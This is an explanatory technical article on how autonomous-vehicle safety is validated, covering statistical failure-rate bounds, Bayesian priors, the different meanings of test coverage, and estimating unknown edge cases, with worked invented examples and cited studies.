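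The saving depends on knowing f, the real frequency. If pedestrians actually run out in one encounter in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The simulation must also include every kind of situation in which the system can fail, because one left out adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. Its camera images must cause the same failures as real ones. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors and surroundings too limited for simulation to replace road driving. They also looked for studies that apply importance sampling to choosing real test routes and found none.

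### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions, so analysts can fit a curve to them and extend it to the point of impact. They choose a measure of danger, such as how little time remained before a collision, and keep only the cases beyond some threshold. A standard curve for such extreme values is

P(danger exceeds the threshold by more than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

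where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly extreme cases thin out. According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and colleagues used this kind of analysis to estimate collision rates from ordinary driving data. Their results agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a zero-failure test. But the estimates depended heavily on the chosen measure of danger and on other choices in the analysis.

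If a collision lies four times σ beyond the threshold, the formula gives the share of near misses that become collisions as 5% when ξ is 0.2 and 0.03% when ξ is −0.2. A modest change in ξ, which sets the shape of the curve, therefore changes the estimated share more than 150-fold, and there are fewest data in the part of the curve where its shape matters most.

The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a car that tends to brake late. It's less plausible for a car whose detector occasionally fails to register a pedestrian at all, because that car may hit someone without having had any earlier near misses.

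### Starting from prior confidence

Developers don't begin road tests knowing nothing about their car. Bayesian inference combines a prior, which states how likely different failure rates are before the test, with the test results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious version that asks the assessor for only a few beliefs. The main one is a confidence θ that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal, a death rate of at most ε per mile. Among all the priors that fit these beliefs, the method uses the one least favourable to the claim. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

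θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's death rate for human drivers, and set the car's goal at a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure beforehand needs 476 million.

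The saving comes entirely from the prior. Those 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and by the same formula an assessor who started at 95% would need no driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high prior confidence could come from a simple safety monitor that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable if the monitor can prevent the accidents in question, but it gives little support for high confidence in a car whose monitor relies on the same learned detector as its planner.

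Betschinske and colleagues are more sceptical, because there is no standard way to turn expert knowledge into a prior. They recommend a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely and reproduces the 3/n bound. The widely used and supposedly neutral Jeffreys prior lowers the bound to about 1.9/n, which cuts the required distance by more than a third without any new evidence.

Once deaths have occurred, Zhao and colleagues' cautious method also needs far more miles than a flat prior does. After 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles to support a fatality rate 20% below the human one, compared with 6.4 billion for a flat prior.

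The confidence that testing can support also depends on how much detail the test log records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers an assessor who has reached 95% confidence in a safety monitor and then sees it fail once. If the log records only that the monitor failed, more failure-free operation can restore the assessor's confidence. If the log also records whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm, then under the same prior beliefs no amount of failure-free operation can. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor almost never makes that type of error, so one such error counts heavily against it. The assessor can regain confidence only by justifying in advance a minimum rate for each type of error. A less detailed log can therefore support a stronger claim about the same monitor. The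 scenarios are illustrative and use no real fleet data.

### What invalidates a bound

A bound holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the claim covers. Developers break this condition when they tune on the test set. If they find 40 misses, add those images to the training data and report zero misses on the same set, they have shown only that the network learned those 40 images. Trying many versions on one test set and reporting the best has a similar effect, even if nobody trains on the images, because each version is another chance to pass by luck.

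The condition also fails when the ODD changes. Suppose a developer extends a service to night driving after a test of 30,000 encounters without a failure, only 1% of which took place at night. The developer has little more than those 300 night encounters to rely on. On their own, they support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, which is 100 times weaker than the overall claim.

Fleets change where they drive. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues of driverless cars in San Francisco. The areas used for early testing had a lower crash risk than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the cars drove more in dense areas, and the crash risk of their routes was more than 30% above the county figure. The early miles are therefore evidence of how the cars performed in easier driving conditions.

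### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Strictly, every software update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. But at the pace Kalra and Paddock assume, 100 cars would need more than 11 years to drive 250 million miles, and developers would update the software many times before then. If the count restarted each time, no version would accumulate enough miles to support a claim about deaths. Zhao and colleagues also argue that it may be unwise to discard relevant knowledge. If an unchanged safety monitor prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may depend little on the part that changed.

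Betschinske and colleagues warn, however, that even small changes to software can significantly alter its behaviour. A retrained version may do better on average but still miss a group of pedestrians that the old one detected.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence can carry over. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim of human-level safety. The distance the new version must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that it's no worse:

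- At 100% confidence, it needs no further miles.
- At 99%, it needs about 19 million miles without a death.
- At 80%, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the estimate for the old version started from a strong prior belief that it met the engineering goal, while the estimate for the new one started from only the weaker belief that it's no worse than its predecessor. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

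The argument depends on whether a developer can justify 99% instead of 80%. One source of evidence is the developer's own history of updates. By the zero-failure bound, showing that at most 1% of updates make the car more dangerous would take about 300 comparable updates, none of which made it more dangerous. Few developers could show this for deaths, because detecting a higher death rate after each update would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

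Replaying recorded sensor data through the new software is more practical, and Betschinske and colleagues describe it as common in the industry. If developers have validated the replay and changed only the software, they can test a new detector on old encounters without driving them again. If they change the camera or its mounting position, the old recordings no longer match what the new car's sensors would record. Replay is also limited for testing a planner, because a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the new version had braked earlier. Developers must also keep the replayed encounters out of the new version's training data, or they are again tuning on the test set.

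## What does a validation coverage percentage count?

A long test is weak evidence if it repeats the same conditions. Developers therefore also report validation coverage, the share of a stated set of requirements, conditions or scenarios that their tests have exercised. The imaginary supplier reported 98% coverage in its brochure.

### Kinds of coverage

Engineers use the word for several quantities, each with its own numerator and denominator.

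| Coverage of | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | requirements with at least one test | all written requirements |
| ODD conditions | values, such as "fog", that appear in at least one test | all values listed in the ODD |
| Scenarios or combinations | those exercised by the tests | all those on the developer's list |
| Recorded traffic | moments or road users that match a scenario in a database | all moments or relevant road users in the recordings |
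| Code | lines or branches that ran during testing | all lines or branches |
| Neurons | neurons activated by at least one test input | all neurons in the network |
| Answered inputs | inputs on which the model gives an answer | all inputs |

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) repeat a view from software engineering that no single definition of coverage is best (*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*). Standards don't provide a single definition either. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* lists coverage of functional and technical requirements as well as coverage of the operational domain. In the scenario language published by ASAM, an industry standards association, "cover" is an instruction to record a chosen value, such as a speed, during a test (ASAM's *Coverage*). Engineers then analyse which values have occurred,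 so the result depends on what they chose to record.

Some of these quantities are easy to raise to 100%. Tests could cover all of SMIRK's requirements, for example, without including anyone who has fallen in the road. Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, because nearly every image passes through the same lines of code.

Some models abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. Their coverage is the share of inputs they answer, not a measure of how thoroughly they were tested. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, weighs this share against the risk of error on the inputs the model answers. Answering less familiar inputs raises coverage but usually also raises the risk.

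SMIRK's anomaly detector had a coverage of 96.8% on close-range pedestrians, meaning that it accepted 96.8% of those the network had found. The emergency brake would miss the pedestrians it rejected. If the supplier's 98% were this kind of coverage, the model would have given no answer for 2% of its inputs.

### One set of tests, five percentages

Suppose a developer describes an ODD with five attributes. The percentages after each value are invented shares of driving.

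| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear 80, rain 15, snow 3, fog 2 |
| Light | day 70, night 20, dusk 10 |
| Road | main urban 40, residential 20, rural 20, motorway 15, car park 5 |
| Other road user | car 60, lorry 15, pedestrian 10, bus 5, motorcyclist 5, cyclist 5 |
| Traffic | moderate 50, light 30, heavy 20 |

These attributes have 4, 3, 5, 6 and 3 values, which give 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 1,080 combinations. They also give 173 pairs of values from different attributes, such as "fog and night". The developer runs six tests:

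| Test | Weather | Light | Road | Other road user | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | main urban | car | moderate |
| 2 | rain | day | motorway | lorry | light |
| 3 | fog | dusk | rural | motorcyclist | light |
| 4 | clear | dusk | residential | cyclist | heavy |
| 5 | rain | night | car park | pedestrian | heavy |
| 6 | snow | night | rural | bus | moderate |

Every value appears at least once, so the tests cover 100% of the ODD's single values. Each test contains ten pairs of values and no pair repeats, so the six tests cover 60 of the 173 pairs, or 35%, which is the most that six tests can cover. They cover six of the 1,080 combinations, or 0.6%.

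Covering every pair of values would take at least 30 tests, one for each pairing of road and other road user. Covering every combination would take 1,080, and adding a sixth attribute with five values would raise that to 5,400. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, 2024) reports that Amersbach and Winner estimated from driving and accident data how many concrete scenarios full coverage would need, found the number too large to test, and proposed grouping scenarios into broader types.

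Instead of counting every combination equally, the developer could weight each one by its exposure, the share of driving in which it occurs. If the attributes are independent, test 1, the most ordinary of the six, represents 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 6.7% of driving. The other five tests together add less than 0.1 percentage points, bringing coverage to 6.8%. The developer could drop those five without noticeably changing the figure.

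Weighting by severity as well changes the figure again. Suppose hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist counts ten times as much as hitting a car, lorry or bus:

coverage = Σ over tested combinations (exposure × severity) / Σ over all combinations (exposure × severity)

This lowers coverage to 2.5%, because people outside cars account for most of the severity-weighted total, and the tests that include them represent very little driving. The same six tests therefore cover 100%, 35%, 0.6%, 6.8% or 2.5%, depending on how coverage is calculated.

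The developer can also change the denominator by redefining the categories. Merging the three traffic levels into one leaves 360 combinations and nearly triples the unweighted coverage of combinations, to 1.7%, without any new tests.

### Situation coverage

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed situation coverage in 2015. According to de Gelder and colleagues, the three wanted a measure that gives a percentage and can reach 100% in practice. This rules out miles driven and failures found, because miles have no upper limit and nobody knows the total number of failures.

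*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) uses the idea to choose tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each test sends the car and one other vehicle into a T-junction on conflicting paths. There are 12 such situations, which differ in where the two vehicles start and where they are going. The software also sets eight environmental conditions, such as fog density and road friction, and divides each into six levels.

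Before each run, the software counts how often it has used each level of each condition and each of the 12 situations. It then draws the next test at random, with the least-used values weighted to be the most likely. This evens out how often the values within each attribute are used, but it can't do the same for the roughly 20 million combinations of values.

To see whether this finds more problems than purely random selection, Tahir and Alexander built a simple self-driving car that brakes when a camera-based detector reports a vehicle close ahead. They planted three faults in it, one at a time. The first made the car ignore any detection below 95% confidence, the second made it react only to vehicles in the exact centre of the image, and the third made it react only when a vehicle was extremely close. They ran each version 100 times with each method.

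| Crashes in 100 runs | Situation coverage | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 30 | 30 |
| High confidence threshold | 58 | 69 |
| Centre of image only | 51 | 54 |
| Very short distance only | 37 | 40 |

Tahir and Alexander count the crashes above 30 as the number of times each fault was triggered. Both methods exposed all three faults, and random selection triggered each slightly more often. With 100 runs per version, differences of this size could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that better coverage finds more faults.

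Tahir and Alexander instead claim that situation coverage makes failure rates more reliable. Random selection tested some situations so rarely that their failure rates were erratic, in some cases 100%, while situation coverage spread the runs more evenly. This helps a developer who wants to know where the car is weak. But 100 runs over 12 situations is only about eight runs each, and eight runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

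### ODD-driven coverage

Situation coverage gives rare and common conditions the same weight. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain Driven Coverage for the Safety Argument*, weight tests by how often their conditions occur, and Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, develop the method further. It works as follows:

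1. Developers specify the ODD and derive types of scenario from it, such as a pedestrian crossing at a junction.
2. For each type they list the quantities that can vary, such as walking speed, and estimate from recorded traffic how often each value occurs.
3. They divide the range of each quantity into sections and choose one test value to represent each section.
4. Each test counts for the probability of the sections it represents. They add these contributions up for each scenario type and then for the whole ODD.

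Suppose 60% of pedestrians walk at between 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second. A test at 1.3 metres per second then counts for 60% of the range of speeds. If the test's crossing angle represents half of all crossings and is independent of speed, the test counts for 30% of the scenario type. The coverage achieved depends on how the system performs as well as on how much the developers test.

The third step is the weak one, because a developer could let one test represent every walking speed and claim 100% coverage. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 requires scenario-based testing without giving a concrete strategy for choosing parameter values, so the standard doesn't prevent this. Weissensteiner and Stettinger illustrate the problem with two suppliers, one with total coverage from coarse tests and another with nearly total coverage from much finer ones. They choose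 test values with k-means clustering, which groups similar values and represents each group by its average, and they propose reporting the variance within the groups alongside the coverage.

To make the variance easier to interpret, Weissensteiner and Stettinger compare it with the variance of a uniform range cut into equal parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, one undivided range has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. Ten equal parts have a variance of 0.0008 each. A developer could then claim, for example, "99% coverage, at least as fine as ten equal parts". They concede that variance is a weak measure of risk. A car may fail only within a narrow range of speeds. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues warn in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from the French research project PRISSMA, that a coarse grid can miss critical cases between its points, while a very fine one takes too much computing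 power.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest a coverage threshold of 99.73%, the share of a bell curve within three standard deviations of its mean. This threshold is a statistical convention and isn't derived from a tolerable number of crashes. The remaining 0.27% is about one encounter in 370, so a car that failed in every untested encounter would be far from meeting a claim of one failure in 10,000. Because the method weights situations by frequency, those left untested will tend to be rare.

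The evidence so far comes from small demonstrations. The 2023 paper applied the method at one intersection with simplified trajectories and reported that its sampling needed significantly fewer scenarios. The 2024 paper used two scenario types at one intersection and took their frequencies from INTERACTION, a public collection of recorded trajectories.

### Coverage of recorded traffic

Many developers take their test scenarios from recordings of real traffic. De Gelder and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO ask whether a database of such scenarios covers the ODD, and whether it covers everything in the recordings. Neither question involves testing a car, so a database can reach 100% coverage before anyone has run a test.

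To measure coverage of the ODD, they sort scenarios into categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and attach tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". They choose a number n of examples that they want for every tag in every category:

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here N is the number of scenarios in a category that have a given tag. Taking the smaller of n and N prevents a surplus of common scenarios from making up for a shortage of rare ones.

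Three other measures concern coverage of the recordings:

- time coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario
- actor coverage is the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario
- actor-over-time coverage is the share of the time a road user is relevant during which they are part of a scenario, averaged over road users

De Gelder and colleagues tried these measures on HighD, a set of drone recordings of cars and trucks at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under study and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, with 18 tags.

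With n set to 10, tag coverage was 100%. With n set to 100, the published counts give 96.6%, although one category, where the car under study changes lanes in front of another vehicle, has only 12 scenarios that include a vehicle moving to the right. The tags describe vehicle types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres, but not weather or light, so even 100% coverage would not show that the database contains any scenarios in rain.

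Time coverage was about 75%. The rest of the time, there were no other vehicles or none were doing anything that matched the ten categories. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories as broad as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also give 100% while missing important information. Falsely detecting scenarios can also raise the figure.

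Actor coverage depended heavily on which road users counted as relevant. It was 100% for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but fell substantially when the count also included vehicles in neighbouring lanes or behind the car. Only one of the ten categories has a vehicle in a main role that could be behind the car throughout.

De Gelder and colleagues also note that adding specific categories helps cover more of the recordings but makes high tag coverage harder to reach, because rare categories contain few examples. They leave it to future work to determine which values would be good enough.

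### Comparing traffic scenes as graphs

Most methods treat conditions one at a time or in small combinations. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, compare the whole arrangement of traffic. They turn each scene into a graph in which every road user is a point and lines connect those who are following each other, driving alongside each other or approaching from opposite directions. They leave out pairs of road users who are too far apart, as well as redundant lines, such as one between the first and last of three cars driving in a row.

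Mühlenstädt and Bause then drew 18 small patterns by hand, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, and searched for them within the larger graphs. They did this for 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, which contains real traffic from six American cities, and for 2,050 scenes they generated in CARLA. The patterns covered 62% of the points overall. This presumably means that 62% of road users belonged to at least one pattern, though the paper doesn't define the figure precisely.

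The comparison between the real and simulated scenes is more useful than the 62%. A "cut-out" at an intersection, where the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and may reveal an obstacle, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. One pattern with oncoming traffic at an intersection appeared in 9.1% of the real scenes and 2.6% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulated scenes (42.3%) than in the real ones (31.8%). A developer who tested only on these simulated scenes would test few cases of some ordinary urban situations.

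Gaps can also exist within a pattern. Where a car had one vehicle ahead and another alongside, the simulation contained too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. Mühlenstädt and Bause also report missing combinations of patterns, such as following together with overtaking. Overtaking isn't among their 18 patterns, so it's unclear what they counted.

Because a hand-drawn list can omit important arrangements, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, with similar scenes receiving similar numbers. Developers could then look for real scenes that have no close simulated equivalent, without defining patterns first. The researchers inspected pairs of scenes with similar numbers and plotted the results, but didn't test whether a driving system fails more often in scenes that the simulation lacks.

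### Neuron coverage

Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests execute, and neuron coverage transfers this idea to neural networks. A neuron is one of the small calculations that make up the network. In the version that Régnier and colleagues describe, it counts as active when its output is above zero:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input / all neurons

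Tools such as DeepXplore and DeepTest generate inputs that increase this share. For example, DeepTest alters the weather in a road image and checks whether the car still steers in roughly the same direction.

In ordinary software, unexecuted code may contain an undiscovered fault, and programs often have separate branches for handling errors. Régnier and colleagues object that neural networks have no such branches. A network can use largely the same neurons when it recognises a pedestrian and when it overlooks one, so activating them all doesn't mean the tests have produced every kind of error. They add that tools guided by neuron coverage tend to generate many invalid images, which people then have to sort out. In their proposed validation protocol, they conclude that coverage metrics of this kind "have limited usefulness".

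Neuron coverage can also approach its maximum after very few images. If each neuron responds to half of all images, independently from one image to the next, ten images will activate about 99.9% of the neurons, yet nobody would consider ten images an adequate test of a pedestrian detector. Régnier and colleagues explain why high neuron coverage is weak evidence, but they don't compare it experimentally with the number of faults found, so they don't establish how weakly it predicts fault finding.

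### Scoring tests by the faults they detect

Mutation testing more directly measures how well tests find faults. Engineers make many copies of a program, called mutants, insert a small fault into each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and run the tests on every copy. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant produces a different result from the original program. The score is the share of mutants killed, excluding any that behave the same as the original on every input.

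*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes inserting faults into the messages that pass between parts of the driving software. One mutant might delete a pedestrian from the detector's output between the second and third seconds of a test. Engineers would use a hazard analysis to choose faults that each represent a real danger.

In Shin's definitions, a test weakly kills a mutant if the fault changes the steering, braking or acceleration but not the safety outcome. It strongly kills the mutant if the fault makes the car break a safety rule that the original car obeyed. The test suite is adequate when it has strongly killed every mutant that can make a difference. Developers then check whether the original car passes the same tests.

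Suppose an engineer creates 50 mutants. Ten never affect the car's controls, and the tests strongly kill 30 of the other 40, so the score is 75%. From the ten mutants that survived out of those 40, the engineer can see which dangerous faults the tests would miss, which no other kind of coverage shows.

It is difficult to decide which mutants to leave out. Shin suggests treating a mutant as harmless if no test in the suite weakly kills it. But if the tests never include a pedestrian, deleting pedestrians from the detector's output will change nothing, and this rule would remove that mutant from the denominator. A test suite could therefore score well because it omits important scenarios. Engineers would need a separate check, such as running the apparently harmless mutants on a broader set of scenarios.

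The proposal has no experimental results yet. Researchers have found that tests which catch simple artificial faults also tend to catch complex real ones, but Shin notes that they have confirmed this mainly for traditional software. Simulators such as CARLA can also behave differently from run to run, so the inserted fault may not be the cause of a different outcome.

### From high coverage to safety

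A scenario usually counts as covered after a single test, so a simple coverage percentage is the same whether a scenario was run once or a hundred times. A car that fails a scenario in one out of five runs still has an 80% chance of passing a single test.

The pass criterion may also be weak. In SMIRK's simulated encounters, for example, two collisions counted as passes. Where "covered" means only "tested", failed scenarios also count toward the percentage.

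A coverage percentage doesn't account for situations missing from the developer's list of attributes, and that list may omit whatever causes the failures. A developer who listed distance, speed and crossing angle, but not clothing, could have tested every combination of them without testing the construction worker that SMIRK handled so poorly.

These objections apply to using high coverage as evidence of safety, but coverage is still useful because low coverage is much easier to interpret. If no test includes fog at night, the developer has no direct evidence about fog at night, however well the car performed in other conditions. Similarly, Mühlenstädt and Bause's simulations contained almost no cut-outs at intersections, which a developer can address by generating more of them. A list of untested cases is more useful for this purpose than the percentage, because a missing 2% could be car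 parks in snow or every pedestrian at night.

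## Can anyone say what share of edge cases has been covered?

The invented brochure also claimed "95% edge-case coverage". Checking this would require knowing how many edge cases exist, and ISO 21448 helps explain why nobody can supply that number. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, based on whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples in the table are invented.

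| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in clear daylight and the detector finds them | Area 2: low sun behind a pedestrian, which developers know causes misses |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd-looking vehicle that nobody considered, but that the car handles well | Area 3: a kind of clothing that the detector fails to recognise and nobody has tested |

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) write that verification concentrates on area 2 and validation on area 3. A dangerous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when testers discover it, and to area 1 once developers have dealt with it.

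Nobody can calculate what share of all hazardous scenarios has been covered, because the total includes area 3, the scenarios that nobody has found yet. The supplier's 95% can therefore refer only to a written list. If the list has 200 entries and the supplier tested 190, the figure is correct for that list, but it doesn't depend on how many scenarios are in area 3.

ISO 21448 doesn't require developers to state what share of edge cases they have covered. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, developers must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria. After release, they must monitor the cars in use, which includes checking how accurate the original risk estimate was. Estimating risk is easier than counting scenarios because it doesn't require knowing how many there are.

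A further difficulty is that researchers define "edge case" differently. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, define it as an unknown and unsafe scenario. By that definition no supplier could list its edge cases, because a listed scenario is known. Hodge and colleagues use the term for statistical outliers, only some of them dangerous, that rarely occur in normal operation and lie on the boundaries of the ODD. A supplier could list these, but would have to say how rare a scenario must be to qualify.

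### Lists from experts and from the road

Many lists of edge cases start with engineers asking what could go wrong. *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems* (Henriksson, Berger and Ursing, 2022) tests occlusion, a common source of errors, by pasting a picture of a cardboard box over the upper body of each pedestrian in a set of street images. The detector's average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.874 to 0.791, and in 8.3% of frames it no longer detected the pedestrian. In one frame, it detected a pedestrian behind the box whom it had missed in the original image, a result experts would be unlikely to predict.

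Experts mostly produce scenarios that are known and hazardous, according to the review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). They are less likely to think of a detail that affects only the network. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a system that learned to classify anything yellow as a road sign because its fair-weather training data included no one in a yellow raincoat. An expert might list both rain and pedestrians without thinking to include coat colour.

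Recorded driving can contain situations that no expert thought of, and it also shows how often they occur. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes a method being developed at Mercedes-Benz, in which production cars would summarise their drives on board and transmit the summaries wirelessly. The company would then derive the probabilities of concrete scenarios from them. But someone must decide in advance what the summaries record, and the resulting list of scenarios can't include anything they leave out.

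Developers can also combine the two sources. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), experts draw a network showing which conditions influence one another, and software estimates the probabilities from data. The paper warns that a scene may look rare in the data by chance.

### Choosing tests by the defects they might reveal

Defect-based testing starts from the ways in which a component or its data could be deficient. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose four steps:

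1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of weather conditions, and identify the kind of defect it addresses.
2. Measure the test set and add data where it falls short of the target.
3. Check whether the component performs worse on the new data. If it does, the new data are useful.
4. Repeat with another measure.

They tried this on a network that recognises stop signs in German photographs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test set. That set had no snowy images, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%.

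Sahu and Carlan's other example shows that coverage can be high even when the list of conditions omits an obvious one. A set of railway images covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.71%. The weather labels included only sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the coverage figure did not account for fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the network's output and the correct answer fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

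Artificial snow and fog may affect a network differently from real weather, so these results identify conditions worth testing but don't estimate real-world performance in them. Sahu and Carlan also tried a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. With it, the miss rate in snow was only 7.9%, but that figure leaves out the images the monitor rejected.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can use software to search for dangerous scenarios instead of writing them down themselves. Karunakaran and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to control the speed of a simulated pedestrian at a crossing from moment to moment. The program earned a reward whenever a car with a simple collision-avoidance system came closer to the pedestrian than the safe distance given by a standard formula. Over as many as 10,000 runs, the pedestrian's behaviour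 was meant to change from random to increasingly troublesome.

The reward design determines what such a search finds. Here a collision gave no reward and ended the run, so the program could get more reward from a long unsafe approach than from a crash. It could also change the pedestrian's speed abruptly between zero and 10 metres per second, close to a sprinter's pace, so some of the failures it could find would involve pedestrians moving in ways that real ones don't.

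Karunakaran and colleagues divide the number of successful runs by the total number of runs and treat the result as the probability that the system meets its specification. But the later runs are deliberately harder, so the result depends on how long the search continues. It isn't a probability for real crossings unless the runs are reweighted by how often the behaviour in them occurs.

### Asking language models for edge cases

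Hodge and colleagues automate the search with two language models running on a laptop. One model writes scenarios from descriptions of the system, its surroundings and its requirements, and the other criticises them. A simulator then runs each revised scenario 50 times. If the system does badly, the first model writes similar scenarios; otherwise, it writes scenarios that differ from its recent ones.

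The system tested was a simulated robot, not a car. It had to visit numbered tiles around a circular arena in the right order without hitting obstacles. The framework and two random generators each produced 512 scenarios. The framework's scenarios led to fewer successful runs and more collisions, but their obstacles were spread less evenly across the arena. Hodge and colleagues expected this trade-off, and they recommend using the framework alongside random generation.

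It's less clear how much the language models contributed. Their scenarios generally contained ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, and some broke the rules with more than ten obstacles. Both random generators used between one and 20 tiles, but one used between one and ten obstacles and the other between five and ten. Scenarios with more tiles and obstacles are generally harder, so the framework may have found more failures simply because its scenarios contained more of both. A random generator that always used ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a better baseline.

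Hodge and colleagues state that their framework has "no absolute coverage metric", because its purpose is to uncover unknown scenarios. The other ways of making a list have no such metric either. All of them can move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, but we can't tell from the number moved how many remain.

### Estimating what a list lacks

The number of unknown edge cases can be estimated to some extent by comparing lists that two teams drew up independently. Suppose one team lists 60 triggering conditions, the other lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's conditions. If it also found half of all the conditions that exist, there are about 100 in total, and the two lists together contain 80 of them.

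This method estimates the share of all triggering conditions that the teams have found, but it assumes that the teams work independently and that every condition is equally easy to find. Engineers with similar training tend to think of the same obvious cases and miss the same others, which makes coverage look better. If 45 conditions appeared on both lists, the estimated total would drop to 67, and the lists would appear to contain 97% of them.

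Good–Turing estimation answers a different question: how likely is it that the next event will be of a type nobody has seen? I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during wartime codebreaking. Suppose a test fleet logs 1,000 events in which the detector was late or wrong, and engineers sort them into types such as "cyclist on a rural road at dusk in rain". They find 140 types, and 35 of these occurred only once. The estimate is

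P(next event is of a new type) ≈ f₁ / n = 35 / 1,000 = 3.5%

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of events. To see why this works, remove one event from the log and ask whether its type appears among the other 999. The type is missing only if it occurred once, and that is true of 35 of the 1,000 events.

The 3.5% is a share of future events, so the developer could reasonably say that about 96.5% of such events belong to types already on the list. This is more informative than the brochure's 95%. The share of all types that the list contains is still unknown, because the unseen ones could be a handful of fairly common types or thousands of very rare ones.

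The distribution of the types also determines whether finding and fixing them one by one can work. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have a heavy tail, meaning that many rare types make up much of the total, it may cost too much to discover enough of them. Suppose two cars each have one such event per 1,000 miles, caused by ten equally common types in the first car and 10,000 in the second. After a million miles, each developer has recorded about 1,000 events. The first has seen each type about 100 times and can work on all ten. The second has seen about 950 types, but about 90% of future events will be of types it hasn't seen. Good–Turing would reveal the difference, because about 900 of the second developer's types would have occurred only once.

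### How the estimate depends on the types

The result depends heavily on how finely engineers define a type. Here are the same 1,000 invented events sorted in three ways:

| Types defined by | Types seen | Seen once | Chance that the next event is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Weather, light, road and road user | 140 | 35 | 3.5% |
| All of these plus distance, clothing and occlusion | 700 | 520 | 52% |

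A developer can lower the figure by defining the types broadly, so each type should be narrow enough that the detector performs similarly on every event in it. SMIRK's construction worker, for example, would not have shown up as a separate type in the first two rows. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* adds that some edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things, such as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. A list of single features would already contain all three, so the combination would not count as new.

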